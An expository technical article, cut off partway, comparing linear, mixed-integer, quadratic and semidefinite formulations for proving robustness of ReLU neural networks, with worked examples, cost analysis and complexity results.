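# Computational complexity of LP, MILP, QCQP and SDP methods for verifying neural networks

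## The verification problem and how its cost is counted

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives no forbidden output for any input in a specified region. Testing cannot prove this, because even a small region holds far more inputs than anyone can run. Most of the research concerns robustness, which means that a classifier's predicted class stays the same when its input changes slightly. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports that work on robustness grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice.

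A verifier usually turns the question into an optimization problem, and how long a proof takes depends mostly on which kind it uses. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) or a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP) can express a network exactly. A linear program (LP) or a semidefinite program (SDP) can only approximate it, but both are far easier to solve in theory.

### The query

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates linear maps with the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$. Layer $l$ takes a vector $x^{(l)}$, computes the pre-activations $z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}$ from learned weights and biases, and applies the ReLU to each entry to get $x^{(l+1)} = \max(0, z^{(l)})$. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The number of neurons, $n$, includes the inputs but not the logits,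 which are linear functions of the last hidden layer.

The input region surrounds a reference input $x_0$, such as a correctly classified image, and is usually a box or an ℓ2 ball. A box lets each coordinate change independently by at most ε ($\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$), while an ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation ($\|x - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon$). Both are convex, but an LP can represent only the box exactly, using two linear inequalities per coordinate. It must approximate the ball, which requires a quadratic inequality.

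Now take the correct class $i^*$ and a rival class $i$. The robustness query asks for the smallest margin between their logits anywhere in the region S:

$$p^* = \min_{x \in S}\; f_{i^*}(x) - f_i(x).$$

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, call the network robust at $x_0$ if this minimum is positive for every rival. Computing $p^*$ exactly is usually unnecessary. Suppose a verifier finds some number L with $L \le p^*$. Every input in the region then has a margin of at least L, so if L is non-negative the rival never overtakes the correct class, and that is a proof. (L = 0 leaves room for a tie, which is why Salman and colleagues ask for strict positivity.)

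Upper bounds on the minimum margin take much less computation than lower bounds, because the margin at any input in the region is an upper bound. If that margin is negative, the input is a counterexample and the query ends with robustness disproved. If the true minimum is 0.3, a lower bound of 0.1 proves robustness, but a lower bound of −0.2 is inconclusive even though the network is robust.

### Bounds on neurons, and relaxations

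The ReLUs are the only obstacle to solving this problem directly, and often only some of them make it harder. Pre-activation bounds are numbers l and u such that the value entering a given ReLU lies between them for every allowed input. If l is positive, the neuron is active and passes its input on. If u is zero or less, it is inactive and outputs zero. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses these definitions and calls the remaining neurons unstable. The stable neurons, whether active or inactive, are linear over the whole region, so they add almost no work for a solver. An unstable neuron has a kink inside its range, which makes the feasible set nonconvex.

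In the first hidden layer, a neuron with weight vector w and bias b has pre-activation $w^\top x + b$. Its exact bounds over the box are $w^\top x_0 + b \pm \varepsilon\|w\|_1$; over the ball, the ℓ2 norm of w replaces the ℓ1 norm. Bounds are harder to compute in deeper layers, because the inputs there are outputs of earlier ReLUs and do not vary independently. One method ignores this dependence and gives loose bounds very fast. Another, bound propagation, passes linear bounds on each neuron back through the network. A third minimises and maximises each pre-activation as a separate optimization problem.

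A relaxation is an easier problem whose feasible set contains that of the original problem. Minimising over a larger set cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxed optimum is a valid lower bound on the margin. For an unstable ReLU, the standard linear relaxation replaces the bent graph between the pre-activation bounds l and u with the triangle that encloses it. Tight bounds are important because a wider interval gives a larger triangle, which allows more combinations of values that no real input produces.

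Tightness is how close the relaxed optimum comes to the exact one, and it can be poor. Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds possible when each nonlinearity is relaxed separately, and used them to find lower bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. A gradient descent attack gave upper bounds 1.5 to 5 times larger. Some of the gap may arise because the attack missed the closest adversarial example. But they also compared their bounds with exact answers from a MILP solver on some networks, and concluded that the relaxation itself is a barrier to tighter bounds. Semidefinite relaxations are of interest because they also constrain products of neuron values, so they can rule out combinations that the separate triangle relaxations allow.

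An incomplete verifier computes one such bound and returns no answer if the bound is negative and it has no counterexample. A complete verifier settles every query if it has enough time, but the exact problem is NP-complete and, according to *E-Globe* (2026), complete methods scale poorly to large networks. Most complete verifiers run an incomplete one inside a branch-and-bound search. They pick an unstable neuron, split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive, and bound each case again. The split neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer adds relaxation error. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that tools built on bound propagation have won every recent edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. A bound that takes more computation therefore has to outperform a fast one repeated many times.

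### Four classes of optimization problem

A **linear program** minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities:

$$\min_x\; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b.$$

A **mixed-integer linear program** is the same problem with some variables restricted to whole numbers, in verification always 0 or 1:

$$\min_x\; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b,\;\; x_j \in \{0,1\} \text{ for } j \in J.$$

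A **quadratically constrained quadratic program** allows squares and products of variables in both the objective and the constraints:

$$\min_x\; x^\top P_0 x + q_0^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^\top P_i x + q_i^\top x + r_i \le 0,\;\; i = 1,\dots,m.$$

A **semidefinite program** has a symmetric matrix X as its variable, and in the standard form that Majumdar, Hall and Ahmadi (2019), in *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming*, use, it reads

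$$\min_X\; \mathrm{Tr}(CX) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Tr}(A_iX) = b_i,\;\; i = 1,\dots,m, \quad X \succeq 0.$$

Here Tr(CX) is a linear function of the entries of X. The condition $X \succeq 0$ means that X is positive semidefinite, i.e. all its eigenvalues are non-negative or, equivalently, $v^\top X v \ge 0$ for every vector v. Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, point out that this amounts to infinitely many linear constraints. They also show that an LP is the special case of an SDP in which all the matrices are diagonal, which explains why much of LP theory carries over to SDPs.

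An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. For example, doubling the size multiplies the running time of a cubic algorithm by eight. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers expect that none exists. The known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, but many individual instances of NP-hard problems are quick to solve.

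LPs and SDPs are convex, and algorithms solve both to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time under standard conditions. MILPs are NP-hard in general. If every $P_i$ in a QCQP is positive semidefinite, the problem is convex, and Vandenberghe and Boyd show how to rewrite it as an SDP. Without that condition, QCQPs are NP-hard in general, since Majumdar and colleagues note that even deciding whether a quadratic function is non-negative on a polytope is NP-hard. An exact encoding of an unstable ReLU is necessarily nonconvex because its graph has a bend, so the QCQPs used in exact verification belong to this NP-hard class.

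### The cost formula

"Polynomial" covers everything from milliseconds to centuries, so a finer account has to separate three factors:

**total cost = number of problems solved × iterations (or branches) per problem × cost of one iteration (or branch).**

The middle factor is the number of solver iterations for an LP or an SDP, and the number of branches for a MILP or an exact QCQP. The work per branch is the work of solving its relaxation, including the solver iterations that takes.

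A classifier with K classes requires K − 1 margin problems per image, one for each rival class. Tight pre-activation bounds add two problems per neuron, one for l and one for u. For example, a network that classifies 28 × 28 images of digits and has two hidden layers of 100 neurons has n = 984 and requires 9 margin problems per image. Bounding every hidden neuron by optimization adds 400 more, or 200 if the formula above is used for the first layer. These bounding problems are somewhat smaller than the margin problems, since each involves only the layers before its neuron, and those within one layer can run in parallel. Still, Salman and colleagues warn that practical networks may need millions of them. If a solver takes a minute per problem and runs them one after another, 9 problems take 9 minutes and 209 take about three and a half hours. A running time per image is therefore hard to interpret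 without knowing how the pre-activation bounds were obtained.

### Interior-point methods

The standard general-purpose algorithm for both LPs and SDPs is the interior-point method. It replaces the hard walls of the feasible set by a barrier, a smooth penalty that rises to infinity at the boundary. For an LP with constraints $a_i^\top x \le b_i$, the method minimises

$$t\,c^\top x \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log(b_i - a_i^\top x)$$

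for a growing sequence of weights t. With a small t the barrier dominates and the minimiser sits well inside the feasible set. As t grows the objective takes over, and the minimisers trace a curve, the central path, that leads to the optimum. To follow the curve the algorithm raises t a little and takes a Newton step: it approximates the function by a quadratic at the current point and jumps to the minimiser of that quadratic. Each Newton step requires the solution of one system of linear equations, and practically all the work of an iteration goes into it.

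How fast t may grow depends on a number ν that belongs to the barrier. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves that one Newton step keeps the iterate close enough to the path if t increases by a factor of $1 + c/\sqrt{\nu}$, where c = 1/16 is small enough. On the path, the objective is within ν/t of the optimum. For an accuracy of δ the algorithm therefore has to raise t from its starting value $t_0$ to about ν/δ, and since log t grows by roughly $c/\sqrt{\nu}$ per step, this takes

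$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\nu}\,\log\frac{\nu}{\delta\, t_0}\right)$$

iterations, or √ν log(1/accuracy) for short.

For the LP above, ν is the number of inequalities. For an SDP with an N × N matrix X, the barrier is −log det X, which goes to infinity as the smallest eigenvalue of X approaches zero, and ν is N. Chewi calls this "perhaps surprising", because a symmetric N × N matrix has N(N + 1)/2 free entries and one might have expected all of them to count toward ν. Each linear inequality alongside the matrix constraint adds one to ν.

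The linear and SDP relaxations of a network therefore have nearly the same iteration bound. A linear relaxation has a few inequalities per neuron. The basic SDP relaxation, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed in 2018, has one matrix of order n + 1 and a few constraints per neuron. So ν is proportional to n in both cases, and multiplying the number of neurons by 100 multiplies either bound by about 10, ignoring logarithmic factors.

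In practice, the number of Newton steps grows even more slowly with problem size. *Convex Optimization* recommends multiplying t by 10 or 20 at a time and taking several Newton steps after each increase, which has a worse theoretical guarantee but works better. It tests random LPs with 10 to 1,000 equality constraints and random SDPs with matrices of order 10 to 1,000, using a hundred instances at each size. The plotted step counts for both fall between 15 and 35. *Interior-point methods for large-scale cone programming* reports that these methods usually take 10 to 50 iterations, almost regardless of the size and type of problem. None of these figures is specific to verification problems. The theory also assumes strict feasibility, which for an SDP means a feasible matrix with only positive eigenvalues, and a relaxation of a network may not have such a matrix.

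Because the iteration counts are so similar, the difference in computation between linear and semidefinite bounds must come from the third factor, the amount of computation per iteration. Andersen and colleagues attribute it to the linear system solved at each iteration, which is typically sparse for a large LP and often dense for an SDP. If semidefinite bounding fails beyond a few tens of neurons, as is often claimed, this linear system is the reason, and a solver that avoids forming it may not have the same limit.

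### Weak duality, or why a solver may stop early

Every minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem whose variables act as prices on the constraints. For the SDP above, the dual is

$$\max_y\; \sum_{i=1}^m b_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad C - \sum_{i=1}^m y_i A_i \succeq 0.$$

Weak duality is the fact that no feasible dual point has a value above the minimum of the original problem. The proof takes one line. For any feasible X and y,

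$$\mathrm{Tr}(CX) - \sum_i b_i y_i = \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(C - \sum_i y_i A_i\big)X\Big) \ge 0,$$

because the trace of a product of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. With diagonal matrices the same line proves it for LPs. Weak duality does not even need convexity, and Salman and colleagues also apply it directly to the exact, nonconvex verification problem.

For a verifier this gives the chain

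dual value ≤ optimum of the relaxation ≤ true smallest margin.

Any feasible y, however far from optimal, thus gives a valid lower bound on the margin. The solver can stop as soon as the dual value reaches zero, because that already proves the margin is nonnegative. A suboptimal solution X of the relaxation gives no such bound, since its value lies above the relaxed optimum and may also lie above the true margin. Interior-point methods produce dual points as they run. Boyd and colleagues show that each point on the central path comes with a feasible dual point whose value is exactly ν/t below the current objective.

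First-order methods, which use only gradients and never solve a large linear system, benefit even more. Each iteration takes little compute, but reaching high accuracy may take thousands of iterations. A robustness query requires high accuracy only when the margin is close to zero. The only requirement for a valid bound is that y is feasible. If a solver satisfies the dual constraint only approximately, the number it returns may not be a valid bound, so the solver has to correct y to make it feasible before the result can serve as a proof.

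## One network written as an LP, a MILP, a QCQP and an SDP

The four formulations differ only in how they represent the ReLU. The linear maps between layers and the input box become linear constraints in all four, though the input box takes a slightly different form in the QCQP and SDP. We can therefore write one ReLU in each formulation and repeat the pattern for each neuron. Below, y is a neuron's pre-activation, with bounds l and u, and z = max(0, y) is its output. We assume l < 0 < u because a stable neuron needs only one linear equation (z = y or z = 0).

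A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to show the differences:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad -\varepsilon \le x_1, x_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

and the task is to maximise $z_1 + z_2$. The example comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, who compare the LP and SDP feasible sets graphically. The bounds themselves are short enough to derive by hand.

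Since this is a maximisation, a relaxation gives an upper bound. To turn the problem into a robustness query, suppose the rival class has the logit $z_1 + z_2$ and the correct class has a constant logit of 2.5ε. The network is then robust if the maximum is below 2.5ε.

We can find the exact maximum by checking four cases. If both neurons are active, the sum is $2x_1$, which is at most 2ε. If only the first is active, the sum is $x_1 + x_2$, and if only the second is active, it is $x_1 - x_2$. Both are also at most 2ε. If neither is active, the sum is zero. So the maximum is 2ε, the smallest margin is 0.5ε, and the network is robust.

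### The LP: three inequalities per neuron

The triangle relaxation of one ReLU is

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(y - l)}{u - l}.$$

The last inequality is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example both pre-activations range from −2ε to 2ε, so the upper lines are

$$z_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + \varepsilon, \qquad z_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + \varepsilon.$$

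Adding them cancels $x_2$ and leaves $z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + 2\varepsilon \le 3\varepsilon$. The LP bound is exactly $3\varepsilon$, because the point $x = (\varepsilon, 0)$ with $z_1 = z_2 = 1.5\varepsilon$ satisfies every constraint and reaches that value. At that input, each neuron in the real network outputs $\varepsilon$. If the rival's logit is bounded only by $3\varepsilon$, the margin could be as low as $-0.5\varepsilon$, so the LP does not settle the query.

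### The MILP: a binary variable for each unstable neuron

To make the linear form exact, add a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z \le y - l\,(1 - a), \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With a = 1, the constraints force z = y ≥ 0. With a = 0, they force z = 0 and y ≤ 0. Nothing else is feasible, so the encoding is exact. The example has two binary variables, whose four joint settings are the four cases above, and the optimum is 2ε.

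Now let a take any value between 0 and 1. A suitable a exists exactly when

$$\frac{z}{u} \le \frac{y - l - z}{-l},$$

and this rearranges to the upper line of the triangle. The triangle LP is therefore this MILP without integrality.

The match depends on the constants −l and u. Meng and colleagues replace both with one large constant M. The MILP still has the same optimum, but the relaxed upper line becomes z ≤ (y + M)/2, which can be much looser. With M = 10ε, the LP bound in the example rises from 3ε to 11ε. A constant that is too small is worse because it makes the proof invalid. Meng and colleagues require only that M exceed the upper bound u, but M must also be at least −l. For example, if −10 ≤ y ≤ 1 and M = 2, the constraint z ≤ y + M becomes 0 ≤ y + 2 in the inactive case. This excludes every y below −2, so a solver could certify a network without considering some of its inputs.

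### The QCQP: exact, and nonconvex

A product can do the work of the binary variable:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge y, \qquad z\,(z - y) = 0.$$

The equation makes z equal to 0 or to y, and the inequalities select the larger. This form is exact without any pre-activation bounds or extra variables, so the optimum of the example is again 2ε. (A MILP is in fact a special QCQP, because a ∈ {0, 1} is the same condition as a² = a.)

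The equation also makes the problem nonconvex. The points (y, z) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) gives a product of 0.25. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, writes z(z − y) ≤ 0 instead. That is equivalent, since the two linear inequalities already make the product non-negative, and it does not help with convexity. The matrix of the quadratic form z² − yz is

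$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is −1/4, so one of its eigenvalues is negative. A convex quadratic constraint would need both to be non-negative.

Meng and colleagues nevertheless describe this encoding as convex, and state that off-the-shelf interior-point methods can solve the resulting QCQP with guaranteed soundness and completeness. This is a mistake, because it would mean that verification, which is NP-hard, takes only polynomial time. Those solvers handle the SDP relaxation of the QCQP, which is convex and gives a sound but incomplete verifier.

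### The SDP: a matrix of products

The relaxation starts by giving every product of two neurons its own variable. Put a 1 and all the neuron values into a vector, here $v = (1, x_1, x_2, z_1, z_2)$, and let $P = vv^\top$. Each entry of P is a product of two entries of v. Write P[xz] for the entry that stands for the product xz, and P[x] for the entry in the first row that stands for x itself. The constraints of the QCQP are now linear in P:

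$$P[z_i] \ge 0, \qquad P[z_i] \ge P[y_i], \qquad P[z_i^2] = P[z_i y_i],$$

$$P[x_j^2] \le (l_j + u_j)\,P[x_j] - l_j u_j, \qquad P[1] = 1, \qquad P \succeq 0, \qquad \mathrm{rank}\,P = 1.$$

Here $P[y_1]$ is short for $P[x_1] + P[x_2]$, and similarly for the other pre-activations. The input bounds appear as the quadratic constraint $(x_j - l_j)(x_j - u_j) \le 0$ because they must limit the diagonal entries of $P$ as well as its first row.

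The problem is still exact, because any matrix that satisfies the last three conditions can be written as $vv^\top$, where the first entry of $v$ is 1. Only the rank condition is nonconvex, and deleting it gives the basic SDP relaxation.

Every positive semidefinite P with a 1 in the corner is a table of averages of some random vector. The first row holds the mean of each neuron, and the other entries hold the means of products. The relaxation therefore replaces one definite input with a probability distribution over neuron values, so the ReLU equation has to hold only on average. The mean of z² must equal the mean of zy, but z need not be 0 or y in any single draw.

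For computing bounds by hand, the geometric picture that both Raghunathan and colleagues and Zhang use is better. The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the inner products of some set of vectors. So give each neuron a vector, and let $\vec e$ be the unit vector that belongs to the constant 1. The value of a neuron in the first row of P is the projection of its vector on $\vec e$. Rank one would mean that all the vectors are parallel to $\vec e$, and without it they can point in any direction. The ReLU equation says that $\vec z$ is perpendicular to $\vec z - \vec y$. This places $\vec z$ on the sphere with centre $\vec y/2$ and radius $\|\vec y\|/2$, so

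$$\vec z \cdot \vec e \;\le\; \tfrac12\left(\vec y \cdot \vec e + \|\vec y\|\right).$$

In the example the input constraints say that $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ have length at most ε. Adding the inequality for the two neurons gives

$$P[z_1] + P[z_2] \;\le\; \vec x_1 \cdot \vec e + \tfrac12\left(\|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\| + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\|\right).$$

The first term is at most ε. By the parallelogram law, the squares of the two lengths in brackets add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2 + 2\|\vec x_2\|^2$, which is at most 4ε². The lengths themselves then add up to at most $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. The bound is therefore $(1 + \sqrt2)\,\varepsilon$, about 2.41ε.

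The relaxation does reach this value. Let $\vec x_1 = \varepsilon\vec e$, let $\vec x_2$ have length ε and be perpendicular to $\vec e$, and place each $\vec z_i$ at the point of its sphere that lies farthest in the direction of $\vec e$. For ε = 1 the matrix, with rows in the order of v, is

$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 1.21 & 1.21 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1.21 & 1.21 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 1.21 & 1.21 & 0.5 & 1.71 & 1.21 \\ 1.21 & 1.21 & -0.5 & 1.21 & 1.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

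This matrix has rank two. The relaxation differs from the network in the third row, where $x_2$ has a mean of 0 but a mean square of 1, as if it were +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The SDP still proves robustness, which the LP could not, because the rival's logit is at most 2.41ε and the correct class's logit is 2.5ε.

### How large each form is

Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of unstable neurons and w the width of the last hidden layer. The table gives the sizes for a general network and for the digit classifier described earlier (d = 784, w = 100 and n = 984) in the worst case, where all 200 hidden neurons are unstable.

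| Form | Variables | Constraints | Digit classifier: variables, constraints | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | n | n + d + 2k | 984, 2,168 | 3ε |
| MILP | n + k, of which k binary | n + d + 3k | 1,184, 2,368 | 2ε |
| QCQP | n | 4n − 3d − w | 984, 1,484 | 2ε |
| SDP | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 4n − 3d − w + 1, and P ⪰ 0 | 485,605, 1,485 | 2.41ε |

The LP and MILP rows include two bounds per input and one equation per stable neuron. The QCQP and SDP rows follow the multi-layer form of Raghunathan and colleagues, which has three constraints for every ReLU, stable or not, and one quadratic bound for every neuron below the last hidden layer. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) builds its QCQP from the same constraints.

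On this network, the SDP has fewer constraints than the LP but almost 500 times as many variables. Its matrix has 1,326 distinct entries at n = 50 and 501,501 at n = 1,000, so 20 times as many neurons require about 378 times as many entries. The larger matrix takes only about 4 megabytes to store in double precision, but the computations a solver has to do with it are a problem.

A verifier can shrink all four forms by substituting out the stable neurons, which leaves d + k variables instead of n, not counting the MILP's binaries. The saving is limited for the digit classifier because most of its neurons are inputs, which remain as variables. Even with only 40 unstable neurons, the SDP's matrix has 340,725 distinct entries.

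In the exact QCQP, the quadratic bounds on hidden neurons are redundant, because the ReLU constraints and the input bounds already determine every value. Once the rank condition is dropped, the quadratic bounds are the main limit on how long the hidden neurons' vectors can grow. Raghunathan and colleagues tried the relaxation without them and could not certify more than 90% of the test images. The quality of a semidefinite bound therefore depends on the pre-activation bounds, as does the quality of the triangle relaxation.

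### What the larger matrix buys

For one ReLU on its own, the additional variables buy nothing. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is itself an input in [l, u]. The inequality for $\vec z \cdot \vec e$, combined with the input constraint, limits the output to

$$z \le \tfrac12\left(y + \sqrt{(l + u)\,y - l u}\right).$$

This curve has the same endpoints as the upper line of the triangle but bows above it in between, unless l = −u, when the two coincide. The SDP therefore allows everything the LP allows and usually more. The difference can be large when the interval is lopsided. For example, if y lies between −9 and 1, the true output and the LP bound are both at most 1, but the SDP allows 1.56, at y = −0.875.

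Both intervals in the two-neuron example are symmetric, so each neuron alone has the same limit in the LP and the SDP. The drop from 3ε to 2.41ε comes entirely from the coupling between the neurons. For $z_1$ to reach the triangle's upper line, $\vec x_1 + \vec x_2$ must have length 2ε, which requires $\vec x_1 = \vec x_2$. For $z_2$ to reach its upper line, $\vec x_1$ must equal $-\vec x_2$. The SDP cannot satisfy both conditions at once, whereas the LP has no constraint that connects the two neurons.

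With more neurons, the coupling matters more. Raghunathan and colleagues take a layer of h hidden neurons over d inputs in [−1, 1], with every weight drawn at random from −1 and +1, and maximise the sum of the hidden outputs. Each pre-activation then ranges from −d to d. At x = 0 every triangle allows an output of d/2, so the LP bound is at least hd/2. For the SDP they prove an upper bound of $\sqrt{hd}\,\|W\|$, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. For random signs, ‖W‖ is of order √h + √d with high probability. Multiplied out, the SDP bound is at most of order

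$$h\sqrt d + d\sqrt h.$$

At h = d = 100, the LP bound is at least 5,000. The largest singular value is about 20, so the SDP bound is at most about 2,000.

The exact optimum grows at the same rate as the SDP bound. Random signs for the inputs give a sum of order h√d. Matching the sign of each input to the sum of its weights gives a sum of order d√h, about 800 in the 100 × 100 case. So the SDP overestimates the optimum by at most a constant factor at any size, while the LP's factor grows with the square root of the smaller of h and d.

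The random network favours the SDP, however, because all its intervals are symmetric and every neuron is unstable. When most neurons are stable, the LP has little to relax. Raghunathan and colleagues saw this on two trained networks with 500 hidden neurons each. On the network where a typical input switched 20% of the neurons, the LP left 22% of test images uncertified and the SDP left 20%. On the network where a typical input switched 75%, the LP left 97% uncertified and the SDP left 20%. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) also reports that LP relaxations work well only on networks trained to make verification easier.

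Linear inequalities can also be tighter than the triangle, which bounds z in terms of y alone and ignores how the inputs combine to produce y. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes the smallest convex set for one neuron over all its inputs, and proves that it can be arbitrarily tighter than the triangle. In the two-neuron example, that set obeys $z_1 \le x_2 + \varepsilon$ and $z_2 \le -x_2 + \varepsilon$. Adding these inequalities gives $z_1 + z_2 \le 2\varepsilon$, which is exact and tighter than the SDP's bound here, even though each inequality involves only one neuron. The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so a solver has to search for the useful ones.

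The two approaches can be combined, because any inequality that holds for the real network can go into the SDP, even if it is redundant in the exact problem. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the ReLU as half the sum of y and |y|, relaxes r = |y| through the constraint r² ≤ y², and keeps the triangle's upper line. The line is redundant given the exact quadratic constraint, but it guarantees that the SDP is never looser than the LP. In the lopsided example above, adding the line to the basic relaxation brings the bound from 1.56 back to 1.

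*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) also adds redundant constraints to a semidefinite relaxation, but for networks whose neurons output only −1 or 1. The resulting bounds are up to 55% more accurate than those of linear relaxations. These networks have no ReLUs, so the 55% figure does not apply to ReLU networks, although redundant constraints can tighten semidefinite bounds there too.

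### When the semidefinite bound is exact

The relaxation gives the exact optimum whenever one of its optimal matrices has rank one. Zhang works out when this happens for the problem of finding the smallest change to an input $\hat x$ that brings the output of the hidden layers within a distance ρ of a target output $\hat z$. This problem differs from the margin problem, and it is more restrictive than an ordinary attack, which only has to cause a misclassification. Zhang reports that the SDP is often loose for ordinary attacks.

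For a single neuron the answer is complete. With a target of $\hat z = 1$, the relaxation is loose exactly when

$$\hat x \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1 + |\hat x|} \le \rho < 1.$$

For $\hat x = -1$, the input has to rise to 1 − ρ, so the smallest change is 2 − ρ. Inside the bad range, the SDP gives $\sqrt{3(1 - \rho^2)}$, which follows from Zhang's formulas. At ρ = 0.75, the SDP bound is 1.15 and the true value is 1.25. At ρ = 0.99, the bound is 0.24 and the true value is 1.01, so the SDP bound can be very poor even for one neuron.

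For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proves two sufficient conditions. One is that $\hat x$ already meets the target, which makes the smallest change zero. The other is

$$\rho < \frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1 + \kappa)} \quad\text{and}\quad \|W\hat x - \hat z\|_\infty < \frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty,$$

where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. The inverse exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. More importantly, ρ is smaller than every entry of the target, so every hidden neuron is active at every output that qualifies. On those inputs the layer is linear, and little remains of what makes verification hard.

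The relaxation is usually not exact for more than one layer. Zhang's smallest example is ReLU(ReLU(x)), which is the same function as ReLU(x) but has a looser relaxation. With one layer, the neuron's vector must lie in a ball around the target. With two, the ball applies to the second neuron and implies a hyperboloid constraint on the first, which is not convex and extends much closer to the origin in directions away from $\vec e$. In experiments on a convolutional network for digit images, the relaxation's success rate reached 100% over a single layer but was 0% over two or more.

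Those rates are somewhat pessimistic for a verifier. Zhang counts the relaxation as exact only if the rank-one solution is unique, because an interior-point method converges to an optimal solution of the highest rank. A verifier needs only the optimal value, which can be correct even if the solver returns a matrix of higher rank.

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) studies DeepSDP, a related relaxation that Fazlyab and colleagues derived with methods from robust control. It proves that DeepSDP is exact for one neuron if the centre of the input interval is at least −b, where b is the neuron's bias. It extends this result to a box of inputs when the weight matrix is diagonal, so that each hidden neuron has only one input. It also claims exactness for one-layer networks over an ℓ2 ball, but that theorem does not hold as stated.

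A network with two inputs and six hidden neurons is a counterexample. Let the weight vectors be ±(1, 0), ±(−1/2, √3/2) and ±(−1/2, −√3/2), with no biases, and maximise the sum of the outputs over a ball of radius ρ around zero. Each opposite pair of neurons adds up to an absolute value |w·x|, and the three absolute values never exceed 2ρ in total. In the relaxation, make $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ perpendicular to each other and to $\vec e$, each with length ρ/√2. All six pre-activation vectors then have length ρ/√2, and each output can reach half of that, for a total of 3ρ/√2 or about 2.12ρ. This solution also satisfies the lifted form of

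$$(z_i - z_j)^2 \le (z_i - z_j)(y_i - y_j),$$

which is valid for every pair of ReLUs, so adding these inequalities would not rescue the claim.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows a narrower result, that its semidefinite relaxation is exact when ReLUs are applied directly to the coordinates of a ball centred at zero. Bound propagation has to enclose the ball in a box, and the relaxation improves on its bound by at most a factor of √N in N dimensions. For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is at most √2 on the unit disc, while the enclosing square allows 2.

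Exactness is possible for every network, but it requires either a harder constraint or a sequence of SDPs. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) gives an exact convex reformulation in which P must be a sum of matrices $vv^\top$ with non-negative v, a condition much harder to handle than $P \succeq 0$. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) solves the ordinary SDP repeatedly, each time adding a linear constraint that excludes the last loose optimum. The gap shrinks to zero as the number of SDPs solved grows.

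## What worst-case theory says about each class

Worst-case complexity describes how running time grows on the hardest instances of each size. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means it is NP-hard and belongs to NP, the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here "yes" means that the network is unsafe. Deciding whether a network is safe is the complementary question, so it is coNP-complete, and most researchers doubt that every safe network has a short proof of safety.

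### From a logical formula to a network

The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, turns a formula with q variables and r clauses into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. A clause whose literals have the values a, b and c becomes

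$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (a + b + c)\big),$$

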